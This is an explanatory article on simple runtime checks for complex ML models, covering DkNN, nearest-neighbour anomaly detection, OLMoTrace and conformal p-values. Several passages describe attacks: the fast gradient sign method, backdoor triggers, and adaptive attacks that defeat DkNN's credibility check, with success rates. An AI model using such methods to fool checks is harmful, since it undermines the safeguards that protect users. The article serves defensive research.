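# Simple checks on complex machine-learning models at prediction time

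## What a check at prediction time is and where the idea comes from

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples, rather than a rule that a programmer wrote. Such models recognise objects in images, translate text and flag malicious software. Large models have millions of adjustable numbers or more, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers whether a particular answer is right. A check at prediction time is a second, simpler procedure that runs each time the model produces an answer. It examines the input, the output or the values the model computed in between, then accepts or rejects the answer. The check does not change the model.

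### Models, predictions and attacks

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, describes how such a function is made. Someone collects examples with the right answers attached, such as software files marked as malicious or benign. The model is written as h_θ(x), where x is the input as a list of numbers and θ stands for the model's parameters. Training adjusts θ until the outputs are close to the attached answers. The developers then measure how often the model is right on examples kept out of training, fix the value of θ and deploy the model. After that, each computation of h_θ(x) for a new x is a prediction, also called inference. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, usually returns a probability for each category, and the most probable category is its answer.

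Accuracy on held-out examples is an average over the kind of inputs that the developers collected. It does not measure performance on other kinds of input, and an ordinary classifier has no way to reject them. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder’s Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives the example of an insurer's model that classifies patients as having a high risk of cancer, a high risk of diabetes, or a low risk. If the model receives the records of a near-sighted patient, it will still return one of these three categories. Better training would not help, because the model has no category for such a patient.

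Attackers can go looking for failures like this, or manufacture them. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the model errs on it. One early recipe, the fast gradient sign method, starts from an image x with true label y and works out, for every pixel, whether making it a little brighter or a little darker would increase the model's error J. It then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

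x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Papernot and colleagues report that a model with close to the best accuracy of its day on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the images this method produced. The method requires the model's parameters θ. An attacker without them can query the model, train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute. The original model often misclassifies the resulting images too.

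These attacks happen after training, whereas in poisoning the attacker tampers with the training data or the parameters. An attacker can combine the two by tampering with a model so that it gives a chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, called a backdoor trigger, and then presenting that pattern at prediction time. The model behaves normally on other inputs.

Security engineers classify damage by the property the system loses. A system has integrity if an adversary cannot make it give wrong outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists a well-known case in which a model misread stop signs as speed-limit signs after someone perturbed the images. Papernot and colleagues describe a car that accelerates because of a misread sign.

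Availability means that legitimate users get a useful answer when they ask for one. Papernot and colleagues note that the term makes sense only for the whole system around a model. In their example, again a car, inputs that force it to stop at once can block a highway. The attacker doesn't need to cause any particular error. If a car stops whenever its vision system is uncertain, anyone who can make the system uncertain can stop the car. This matters for checks because a check deliberately makes a system treat some inputs as uncertain.

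### The proposal of 2018

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) protect integrity by distrusting any answer that the training data do not support, rather than by making the model right on every input, including hostile ones. Their procedure compares an input with the training examples that the network processes most similarly. In the conclusion, they generalise from this procedure and recommend "simple inference procedures as ancillary validation of the predictions of complex learning algorithms". They describe such validation as a potentially new avenue to security in machine learning and expect it to help with open problems that include availability and integrity.

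The idea takes up a few sentences at the end of a paper about one algorithm, and Papernot and McDaniel do not say there what makes a procedure simple. Of the two properties they name, integrity is the easier one to see a check protecting, because nobody acts on a wrong answer that the check rejects. It is much less obvious how a check would protect availability, because rejecting an answer also leaves some legitimate user without one. A check could help where wrong answers bring down the surrounding system. Papernot's example is a network controller containing a learned intrusion detector, where a loss of integrity in the detector can make the whole network unavailable. In other systems, a check on its own can only reduce the number of answers users get.

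### Admission control

Papernot developed the idea in October of the same year, in a keynote at AISec, a workshop on security and machine learning. He calls it admission control. The model runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which nothing reaches the user directly. A separate procedure inspects each input and output pair, and the system then releases or withholds the output. He presents this as a complement to model assurance, the effort to establish before deployment that a model meets its security requirements. Assurance can miss problems, just as a program can comply with its security policy and still contain a buffer overflow (a memory error that attackers exploit), and admission control is meant to catch what assurance missed.

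The idea of a check at prediction time comes from the reference monitor in computer security, a component that every request for a guarded resource must pass through. Papernot treats users as the sources of requests, queries as the requests, and the model or its prediction as the resource. The analogy is imperfect because a conventional monitor relies on knowing who is making a request, and many learned systems, such as search engines, barely authenticate anyone. The decision therefore has to depend on the content of the input and output, which an attacker may have written. Papernot wants the check to stop inputs crafted to make the model err, as well as reconnaissance, in which someone collects replies to copy the model and prepare other attacks.

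*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and Papernot's keynote applies them to machine learning. Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the original passage and the reasons it gives.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless some condition for granting it holds. If a mechanism that grants permission explicitly has a bug, it will tend to refuse someone it should have let in, that person will complain, and an engineer will find the bug. If the mechanism instead lists what to keep out, a bug lets somebody in and may go unnoticed in normal use. By the same reasoning, a check on predictions should release an answer only on positive evidence, rather than release everything except inputs that resemble known attacks. Papernot's simplest example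 is a system that withholds low-confidence predictions. He concedes that this check is weak, because an attacker can adapt to the threshold and can modify the input to raise the model's confidence. It does make an attack harder.

Economy of mechanism, the advice to keep a design small and simple, makes holes in a protection mechanism easier to find. Ordinary use does not reveal these holes, because ordinary users never try the improper paths. Someone has to read the code line by line, and that works only if there is little of it. This is probably the best argument for the word "simple" in the 2018 proposal. Papernot adds that machine learning makes the principle hard to follow, since many of the weaknesses come from the training methods.

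Complete mediation means that every access to every object must pass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. For a deployed model, complete mediation requires checking every prediction before it reaches users, and their caution suggests that earlier results should no longer count once the developers retrain the model.

Another principle, open design, holds that a mechanism should not depend on its attackers' ignorance. A check must therefore work against an adaptive attacker, who knows the check and designs inputs to defeat the model and the check together.

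A gate needs a policy to enforce, and Papernot identifies the lack of a formal one as the main gap. Informally, people want a model that has no implementation errors, does its task on all valid inputs and does nothing else. In 2018 he said that nobody knew how to state this with precise semantics. The set of valid inputs is itself poorly defined, and people use machine learning partly to find out what belongs to it. Privacy research has a formal definition in differential privacy, which bounds how much any single record can change an algorithm's output, but he saw no equivalent for integrity. The situation has not changed much. In 2025, NIST still described many defences as adopted because they appear to work in practice.

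An admission-control check for a learned task tests a proxy, such as confidence or resemblance to earlier data, rather than the real requirement. The check errs when an input or output satisfies one but not the other. A stricter threshold stops more adversarial examples but usually causes more false rejections, in which the check refuses legitimate inputs or correct outputs.

### Why checking can be easier than computing

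For many problems, confirming an answer takes far less work than finding it. This idea, from an older branch of computer science, gives reason to hope that a small procedure can usefully check the output of a big one.

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes more work than checking a proposed pair. Someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times before finding that 83 times 97 works, but checking that answer takes one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. If a 200-digit number is the product of two 100-digit primes, schoolbook multiplication confirms the factors with about 10,000 single-digit products, which a computer can do almost instantly, while trying candidates in order could take something like 10^100 attempts. Faster ways of factoring exist, but no known method for ordinary computers is nearly as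 fast as multiplying.

Multiplying the factors exposes a wrong pair whether it came from a buggy program, a guess or an enemy. The most an enemy can do is withhold the factors, which reduces availability but not integrity. The check guarantees only what it tests. If it doesn't require both numbers to exceed 1, it accepts "1 and 8,051". Multiplication also can't confirm a program's claim that a number has no such factors, so the user needs another kind of evidence for that.

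Manuel Blum and co-authors turned this asymmetry into a research programme from 1988 on. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) credits *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) with drawing attention to it. A program checker in Blum's sense is an efficient, usually randomized procedure that accepts or rejects a particular result of another program with high confidence, but not certainty.

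McConnell and colleagues survey a variant in which the program, called a certifying algorithm, returns its output y for an input x together with a certificate w, evidence that this one output is correct. A separate checker receives x, y and w, and accepts only if w proves that y is right for x. Their first example is a network of points and lines, where the task is to say whether every point can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. If the answer is "yes", the program also returns the colouring, and the checker looks at each line in turn. If the answer is "no", it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours along a loop have to alternate, so the starting point of an odd loop would need to be both red and green. The user has to understand only this argument, not the proof that every uncolourable network contains an odd loop.

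Certificates can also make a hard check easy. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses sorting as an example. Checking that a list is in order takes one pass. Checking that it has exactly the same entries as the original list is about as hard as sorting it again, unless the program also reports where each entry came from, in which case one pass is enough. The article describes the gain as a transfer of trust from a complicated, unverified program to a simple, verified checker. Proving the complicated program correct instead can take a lot of work; the proof for one 1,000-line piece of a compiler took a 10,000-line proof script and more than a person-year of expert work.

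Bartsch and Goerigk previously applied the approach to an artificial intelligence program, a safety-critical expert system, in *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results*. They filtered each result through a test at run time instead of proving the system correct in advance, and used a theorem prover to show that any result that passes the test is correct. This gives partial correctness, meaning that the system sometimes returns no answer but any answer it does return is right.

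### Three questions for a check

The properties in the examples above, such as sorted order, a valid colouring and a correct product, all have short definitions that don't refer to the program being checked. The correct label for a photograph usually has no such definition. It is whatever a competent person would say on looking at the picture, and no formula takes the pixels and the word "panda" and returns true or false. Someone with such a formula could try each possible label and would hardly need the model.

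Not every learned task is in this position. Papernot and McDaniel point to malware detection, where a virtual machine can often run the suspicious file and show what it does. For images, the 2018 proposal has the same structure as program checking, with an untrusted producer and a simpler examiner, but it lacks what gave program checking its guarantees. It therefore has to test a different property of the prediction, and much confusion about checks comes from mixing up the properties they test.

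Suppose a stop sign has stickers on it and a car's classifier returns "speed limit".

One kind of check tests whether the data support the prediction. It compares the picture with earlier labelled pictures and rejects the prediction if the most similar ones have different labels or if none are similar. Acceptance means that the answer fits the earlier examples under a chosen measure of similarity, but it does not prove the answer right. An attacker can target the similarity measure as well as the classifier. The check may also lack the independence of certifying algorithms. Papernot and McDaniel, for example, measure similarity by the network's own internal values, so their check depends partly on the network it is supposed to examine.

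A check at prediction time can test whether a model's output satisfies a stated property. For example, a rule might forbid a self-driving car from speeding up within a set distance of a junction, whatever its classifier returns. If the rule and the car's sensors are sound, any output the check accepts is guaranteed to satisfy the rule. The classifier's label can still be wrong, and the rule covers only the situations its writer thought of.

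A customer who pays to use a particular model over a network may want proof that the provider ran that model on the given input and did not substitute a cheaper model. Cryptographic proofs can provide this, but they don't show that the model's answer is correct. In the stop sign example, the proof would succeed because the promised model did return "speed limit".

### What happens after a rejection

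A check's verdict is useful only if the system acts on it. The simplest response is abstention, which means withholding the prediction. Software engineers used abstention before machine learning did. *Self-Stabilizing Programs* defines a self-checking program as one that, for any legal input, returns either the correct output or a message that the output may be incorrect. Abstention suits a search tool or a diagnostic aid whose user can look elsewhere, but it works poorly for a fast-moving car, which has to do something in the next second.

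A system can instead hand over to a fallback, a simpler or safer system that answers when the check rejects. Papernot suggests a related arrangement, in which a robust model that needs more compute handles queries from untrusted sources, and a model that needs less compute or is more accurate handles the rest. The fallback has to be good enough to handle the inputs it receives, and an attacker who can trigger rejections at will can choose when it answers. If the fallback is weaker than the model in some respect, triggering a rejection may be all the attacker needs to do.

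The last option is to send the case to a person. The case still gets an answer, though later, and the person's label can be added to the training data. Papernot recommends labelling weakly supported inputs first for that reason. But reviewers are few and slow compared with a model, and an attacker who can easily trigger rejections can fill their queue.

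## Comparing a prediction with the training data

Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel described in 2018, works with an already trained network. To check a label for a new input, it finds the most similar training examples and counts those with a different label. The higher the count, the less the training data support the label being checked.

### How DkNN works

Each layer of a deep neural network turns the list of numbers from the layer before it into a new list, called a representation of the input. In an image classifier, the early lists typically record simple shapes and colours, later ones record parts of objects, and the last one gives a score for each category.

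Nearest-neighbour classification, an older method that needs no network, labels a new point by majority vote among the k labelled points closest to it. It does badly on most real images because the distance between two pictures in raw pixels often has little to do with what they show. DkNN instead measures the distance between representations at every layer of a network.

Before the system goes into use, its developers run every training example through the network and store the representation at each layer, along with the example's label. When a new input x arrives, DkNN does the following:

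1. It runs x through the network and keeps the representation at each layer.
2. At each layer λ, it finds the k training examples whose stored representations are closest to that of x.
3. It collects the labels of those k examples in a list Ω_λ, repeats included.
4. For each possible label j, it counts the entries in all the lists that differ from j.

The search in step 2 takes the most computation, since the early layers of even a small network can put out more than ten thousand numbers per image. Papernot and McDaniel speed it up with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts the stored lists into buckets using a function that tends to put similar lists in the same bucket. The search then compares x only with lists in matching buckets, measuring similarity by the angle between two lists. This is faster, but it can miss a true neighbour in another bucket.

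The count in step 4 is the nonconformity score, which measures how poorly an input with a candidate label fits earlier labelled data:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{ i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j }|

With l layers, the score runs from 0, when every neighbour has label j, to l × k, when none does. A score means little on its own. Forty disagreeing neighbours might be normal for blurry photographs and alarming for clean scans. DkNN therefore needs a calibration set, a batch of labelled examples that played no part in training. It computes each calibration example's score with its true label, which gives a collection of scores A. The p-value of label j is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one:

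p_j(x) = |{ a ∈ A : a ≥ α(x, j) }| / |A|

DkNN then returns a label and two numbers:

prediction = the label j with the largest p_j(x)

confidence = 1 − the second-largest p-value

credibility = the largest p-value

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that limits how often a correct label gets a low p-value, provided the new inputs resemble the calibration data in a precise sense.

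### A worked example

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and a picture could show a cat or a dog. The search finds these neighbours:

| Layer | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

The score for "cat" counts the neighbours that aren't cats, 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. The score for "dog" is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. Suppose the ten calibration examples have scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. Two of them are at least 7, so the p-value of "cat" is 0.2. One is at least 8, so the p-value of "dog" is 0.1. DkNN predicts "cat" with credibility 0.2 and confidence 0.9.

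The high confidence reflects only how badly "dog" fits, and "cat" fits almost as badly, since the two labels differ by one neighbour out of fifteen. Papernot and McDaniel describe confidence as how likely the prediction is to be correct given the training set, but this example is a reason not to read it that way. Credibility is more useful for a check. It is low here because only two of the ten calibration examples fit their own labels as poorly as this picture fits "cat".

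DkNN's answer also probably differs from the network's. Four of the five neighbours at the last layer are dogs, so the network most likely answered "dog", but the neighbours at earlier layers gave another class more votes overall. DkNN looks for this kind of disagreement between layers. Papernot and McDaniel reason that if the network gets a picture wrong, some layer must have moved its representation from the right class towards the wrong one, and the neighbours' labels should change at that layer.

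The DkNN paper does not set a credibility cut-off below which the system should refuse to answer, so whoever deploys DkNN as a check has to choose one. With a cut-off of 0.25, the system would withhold this prediction.

### The experiments of 2018

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Street View) and GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign). For each set, they trained a network with four or five layers. They chose k = 75 by grid search and took calibration sets of 750 examples (850 for GTSRB) from the test data.

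DkNN gives its own label, which was about as accurate as the network's on unaltered images. DkNN was right 99.1% of the time on MNIST, against 99.2% for the network alone, and did slightly better than the network on SVHN (90.9% against 90.6%) and GTSRB (93.6% against 93.4%).

Papernot and McDaniel next tested the networks on images unlike those they were trained on. They showed the MNIST network letters from A to J and digits rotated by 45 degrees. They showed the SVHN network rotated house numbers and photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, another standard image set. DkNN's credibility averaged 6% on the letters and 9% on the rotated digits, while the network's top probability averaged 33% and 31%. For the SVHN network, credibility averaged 15% on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 18% on the rotated numbers, while the top probability averaged 52% and 33%.

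This comparison somewhat favors DkNN, since the top probability among ten classes can never fall below 10%, while credibility can fall to zero. A better comparison is with credibility on ordinary images. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt DkNN for MNIST in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, and its credibility averaged 66% on ordinary digits, so credibility of 6% or 9% is a real drop.

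Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but disagreed with the official label. They found that many of these labels were wrong or debatable. One image showed a handwritten 4 labeled as a 9.

A human reviewer can also examine the neighbours for possible causes of an error. Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cissé found that a popular image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", which they linked to racial bias in the model. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images with that label. Seven showed Black basketball players and three showed white ones, and the ball was often in the air near the top of the frame, as in Obama's picture. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours became white tennis players on grass.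 They conjectured that the ball had contributed to the original error, perhaps alongside skin colour. A reviewer would need further experiments to test such a hypothesis.

The last group of experiments used adversarial examples. Papernot and McDaniel made them with the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it that takes many small steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small overall change that makes the network err. The table shows how often the network alone and DkNN still gave the right label.

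| Images | Fast gradient sign: network / DkNN | Iterative: network / DkNN | Carlini-Wagner: network / DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1% / 54.9% | 0.7% / 16.8% | 0.7% / 94.4% |
| SVHN | 9.3% / 28.6% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 4.7% / 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3% / 22.3% | 6.5% / 13.6% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

DkNN was more accurate than the network in every case, though it was still wrong more than four times in five under the iterative attack. Papernot and McDaniel emphasize credibility more than accuracy. On GTSRB, most adversarial examples had credibility below 0.5, while the network often gave the wrong label a score above 0.9 under the two gradient-based attacks. But rejecting every image with credibility below 0.5 would also reject many ordinary images.

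The Carlini-Wagner images had the fewest neighbours sharing the network's wrong label, which is probably why DkNN so often recovered the right one. All three attacks targeted the network, and none tried to fool the neighbour search.

### Attackers who know the check

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked DkNN itself, assuming an attacker who knows the training set. They altered each image so that its first-layer representation moved towards that of a similar-looking image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They argued that these successes weren't clear failures of the check, because the altered images had become ambiguous or looked like the wrong digit. They based this on their own inspection of a sample and did not report asking other people to label the images.

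In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner showed that an attacker who knows the check can defeat it by slightly altering the input, and that rejecting predictions with low credibility stops only some of these altered inputs.

Refusing every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 also reduced accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits from 98.83% to 91.15%. Some loss is expected, because about one ordinary input in ten should have a p-value below 0.1 for its true label. Papernot and McDaniel's results suggest that the loss would be larger on SVHN and GTSRB, where more of the unaltered images have low credibility.

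Sitawarin and Wagner still thought neighbours were worth using, and they simplified the design in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019). To make the classifier itself harder to fool, they froze a trained network, kept only one layer's representation of each training image and replaced the rest of the network with a majority vote among the 75 nearest neighbours. Their system used an exact search rather than hashing and had no credibility score.

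Robustness here is the average size of the alteration that the attack needed to change the answer, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For an ordinary MNIST network, the neighbour vote raised this from 1.47 to 2.11, while accuracy on unaltered digits barely changed (98.8% to 98.7%). On CIFAR-10, the vote made an ordinary network easier to fool, cutting the average from 0.21 to 0.14. It raised the average from 1.24 to 2.30 for a network trained on adversarial examples, but that network was right on only about 80% of unaltered images, compared with 93% for the ordinary one. So a neighbour search can't make up for a bad representation, because if small changes to a picture move its representation a long way, they also change its neighbours.

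Such figures overstate robustness when the attack is weak. One of the MNIST networks looked extremely robust until Sitawarin and Wagner tried a different attack, which found much smaller alterations. They therefore also built a version with a certificate that does not depend on any particular attack. It uses a single neighbour and a network whose representation of an input never moves further than the input does. Let m be the distance from x to the nearest training example of any other class, minus the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. An alteration of size δ can shorten the first distance by at most δ and lengthen the second by at most δ, so the label cannot change while δ is below m/2. If the nearest "4" is 3 units away and the nearest other digit is 5 units away, no alteration smaller than 1 can change the answer from "4".

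A nearest-neighbour search on the network's first layer could certify 80% of MNIST test images against alterations smaller than 0.5 and 36% against alterations smaller than 1. An ordinary undefended network fails at about 1.5 on average. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system, but it only shows that the label is stable, so a certified prediction is still wrong if the nearest neighbour has the wrong label. Searching raw pixels instead certified slightly more images (81% and 41%). This works on MNIST because its digits are centred and plain enough for pixel distance to be a useful measure of similarity.

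### Is the check simple?

DkNN is simple by the usual standards for inspecting code. Its steps fit into fifteen lines of pseudocode, and its arithmetic consists of counting. When it rejects an input, it can identify the training examples responsible.

This check stores too much data for anyone to audit line by line. With the layer sizes that Papernot and McDaniel list for MNIST, one image produces 12,544 numbers at the first layer, 3,200 at the second, 128 at the third and 10 at the last. The 60,000 training images therefore produce about 950 million numbers, which take up 3.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. The network being checked has about 710,000 parameters, which take up less than 3 megabytes, so the check needs more than 1,300 times as much storage as the model.

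A large table is still easier to understand than a large network, because each row comes from one training example with a known label. Approximate search tools make speed less of an obstacle, and Sitawarin and Wagner point to a system by Dubey and colleagues that searches more than a billion images. But the operator must keep the training data, or at least representations of them, available wherever the model runs. That could be awkward for a hospital, especially if reviewers see other patients' records as explanations.

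DkNN measures similarity using the representations of the same network whose answer is in doubt. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) lists DkNN among attempts to validate a classifier's predictions independently, but that independence is limited because the network's representations determine which neighbours are chosen, even though the neighbours' labels come from outside the network. If the network represents two kinds of object in nearly the same way at every layer, the search returns the wrong neighbours, whose labels all match the wrong answer.

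The labels also need to be correct. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) presents a method that corrects for wrong labels during training, before it stores any representations for comparison. An attacker who can tamper with the stored examples could do more harm than careless labelling.

DkNN adds up the disagreeing neighbours across layers, so a disagreement at the first layer, where neighbours often have mixed labels, counts as much as one at the last. Raghuram and colleagues instead test each layer separately, comparing the mix of labels among the neighbours with the mix that is normal for that layer and class, and then combine the results. SelfChecker, one of the tools that *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compares, estimates how densely the training examples lie around the new input's representation at each layer,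 rather than counting neighbours.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The most widely used relative of DkNN today is a good deal simpler. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, keep a single representation per training example, from the layer just before the output, and scale each one to length 1. For a new input with representation z*, the check computes the distance to the k-th nearest stored representation z_(k) and accepts the input if that distance is small enough:

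accept if ‖z* − z_(k)‖ ≤ t

Setting the threshold t requires only familiar data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes computing the same distance for every example in a reference set, sorting the distances, and choosing the one that leaves the desired share above it. With 1,000 reference examples and a tolerance of 5% false rejections, t is the 950th smallest distance.

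Sun and colleagues tested the check on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using five other image collections as unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the check let through 29% of the unfamiliar ones on average. A check on the network's top probability let through 58%. Mahalanobis distance, an established alternative that summarises each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and measures the distance to the nearest cloud, let through 38%. Like Sitawarin and Wagner's defence, the nearest-neighbour check depends heavily on the representation. When the network was trained to pull images of the same class closer together, the check let through 11% of the unfamiliar images. Even with this training, it let through 39% of images from CIFAR-100, which resemble those of CIFAR-10 much more closely.

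DkNN checks whether similar training examples have the predicted label, while the simpler distance check ignores labels and tests only whether similar examples exist. A cat that the network mistakes for a dog will usually pass the distance check, because the training set contains many cats. The distance check can catch inputs outside the model's competence, such as the near-sighted patient in Papernot's insurance example, but it is poorly suited to catching ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs.

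*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses labels to give the user an explanation. In one test, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 was given the digits 6 to 9, and it labelled an 8 as a 3. The system displayed the closest 3s next to the closest examples of other digits. The 8 was nearer to the 2s than to the 3s, which gives the user good reason to distrust the label. As an automatic filter set to accept 95% of the familiar digits, the method also accepted 44% of the unseen ones, which is poor for such simple images.

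Researchers still use nearest-neighbour distance as a standard baseline. *Catalyst* (2026) defines the score as the average distance to the k nearest stored examples instead of the distance to the k-th. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, includes versions with k = 20 and k = 50 among its 17 detectors. Newer methods sometimes beat it. For example, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports better results from a version of Mahalanobis distance that uses several layers. None of these comparisons tests an attacker who knows about the check, so their error rates apply only to inputs that are unfamiliar by accident.

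### Linking a language model's output to its training text

The comparison is harder for language models, because their training data run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and most answers have no label that neighbouring training examples could share. One option is to search the training text for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published their training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

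OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. To avoid showing common phrases, it keeps only the stretches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents containing each one. Finally, it merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer as a whole.

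The search is fast because the tool lists every ending of the training text alphabetically in advance. If the whole training text were "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be "cat sat on the mat", "mat", "on the mat", "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat", "the mat". To find the longest match for the start of "the cat slept", the tool finds where that phrase would go in the list, which is between the last two entries. The longest match must begin one of those two entries, so the tool checks only them and finds "the cat". Each starting point in the model's output needs only one lookup, however long the match. On a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disk storage, tracing an answer of 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on average.

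In one example, OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and showed documents that contain it, often with a link to the original web page, so a user could judge the source. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as supporting evidence, or as proof that the document caused the output. A false claim repeated on many websites will match as well as a true one, and a correct sentence in new wording may not match at all. OLMoTrace also has no threshold for rejecting an output, so a person has to do the checking.

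Showing that a document caused an output is a separate problem. *TRAK* (2023) studies this problem as fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that make a model produce a given fact. Its test trains a model further on a set of abstracts, then checks whether a method can find the abstracts that state the facts the model gets right only after this training. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, a classical method for tracing causes, too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. They assume that text matching an output is likely to have influenced it.

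Finding a possible source for a model's output does not show that the model memorised it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two, and separates both from deciding whether the reuse is plagiarism. Some claims about these tools go further. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, uses OLMoTrace on a short biography of Celine Dion and describes the process as identifying memorised content. But a stock phrase such as "born on March 30, 1968, in" could appear in an answer without the model having memorised any particular page.

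Exact matching also easily misses software that a model reproduces with renamed variables, because the renaming breaks up the long matches. Gurioli and colleagues propose a system in which a learned model with 300 million parameters picks the 100 most similar snippets from the training data, and then Winnowing, an older algorithm for detecting plagiarism, ranks them by comparing short fingerprints of the code. On a collection of 100,000 snippets with some of the names replaced, the combination matched Winnowing alone for fragments of 30 tokens and beat it by up to 5.4% for fragments of 60 tokens or more. It also avoids comparing each fragment with the whole collection.

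This resembles program checking in that a complex model proposes candidates and a simple procedure compares them. However, the fingerprints can only confirm that a proposed snippet is similar. They can't find the true source if the learned model fails to propose it, so a report that no source exists is much weaker evidence than a match. Like OLMoTrace, the system also needs access to the training data, so if a model's developer keeps the data private, only the developer can run it.

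## Statistical guarantees for accepting or refusing a prediction

The conformal guarantee behind DkNN's p-values applies to any model and any nonconformity score, provided that the new input is exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the new input and the calibration examples is equally likely. Drawing them all independently from the same source ensures this.

The guarantee is that, for any number e between 0 and 1, the true label has at most probability e of getting a p-value of e or less. With e = 0.05, this should happen at most one time in twenty.

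### Where the guarantee comes from

Suppose that the n calibration examples have scores α₁ to αₙ and that the new input has the score αₙ₊₁ with its true label. The standard p-value is:

p = (1 + |{ i ≤ n : αᵢ ≥ αₙ₊₁ }|) / (n + 1)

If the n + 1 scores are all different, the numerator is the new score's position when they are sorted from highest to lowest. Exchangeability makes every position equally likely, so each has probability 1/(n + 1). The p-value is at most e only if the position is at most e(n + 1). There are at most e(n + 1) such positions, so the probability that the p-value is at most e is no more than e. With 19 calibration examples and e = 0.05, for instance, only the top position out of 20 qualifies. If some scores are tied, the formula places the new score last among those tied with it, which can only raise its p-value.

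The argument fails if the developers calibrate on the network's training examples. A network fits those examples unusually well, so their scores would be too low and ordinary new inputs would look strange by comparison.

The "plus one" counts the new input itself. The 2018 DkNN formula leaves it out and divides by n, so a score above every calibration score gets a p-value of zero, even though a true label scores that high with probability 1/(n + 1). With ten calibration examples, a true label gets a DkNN p-value of 0.1 or less whenever its score is among the top two of eleven, which happens 18% of the time rather than 10%. With the 750 examples that Papernot and McDaniel used, the rate is 76 in 751, or 10.1%, so the omission hardly matters. In the small cat-and-dog example, however, the standard formula raises the credibility of "cat" from 2/10 to 3/11, or 0.27, so a system with a cut-off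 of 0.25 would release the answer instead of withholding it.

### What the guarantee covers

A check can reject a prediction when its credibility, the largest p-value of any label, is at most e. A rejection then means that the true label's p-value is also at most e, which happens with probability at most e if the input is exchangeable with the calibration data. The guarantee therefore limits false rejections, so it mainly concerns availability. It still holds for ordinary users while an attacker sends other inputs, as long as the attacker can't change the model or the calibration data.

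The conformal guarantee does not limit how often a wrong label gets a high p-value, so whether a conformal check catches errors depends on its score. A check that used a random number as its score, ignoring the input, would still satisfy the guarantee but would release almost every wrong answer.

Conformal methods often return a prediction set, which contains every label with a p-value above e. The set includes the true label with probability at least 1 − e. If a system answers only when the set contains a single label, the share of wrong answers can exceed e. For example, if e is 0.1, the sets can miss the true label for about 100 of 1,000 inputs. If 600 inputs get a single label and all 100 misses are among them, 17% of the answers are wrong.

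The guarantee also holds only on average across inputs. If a tenth of a car's pictures come from night driving, a check with e = 0.1 could reject every night picture and no daytime picture without violating the guarantee. The operator can calibrate separately for day and night, which gives a guarantee for each, but this takes enough labelled examples of both. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well. With 750 calibration examples and e = 0.1, the long-run rate for one set will usually be between 8% and 12%.

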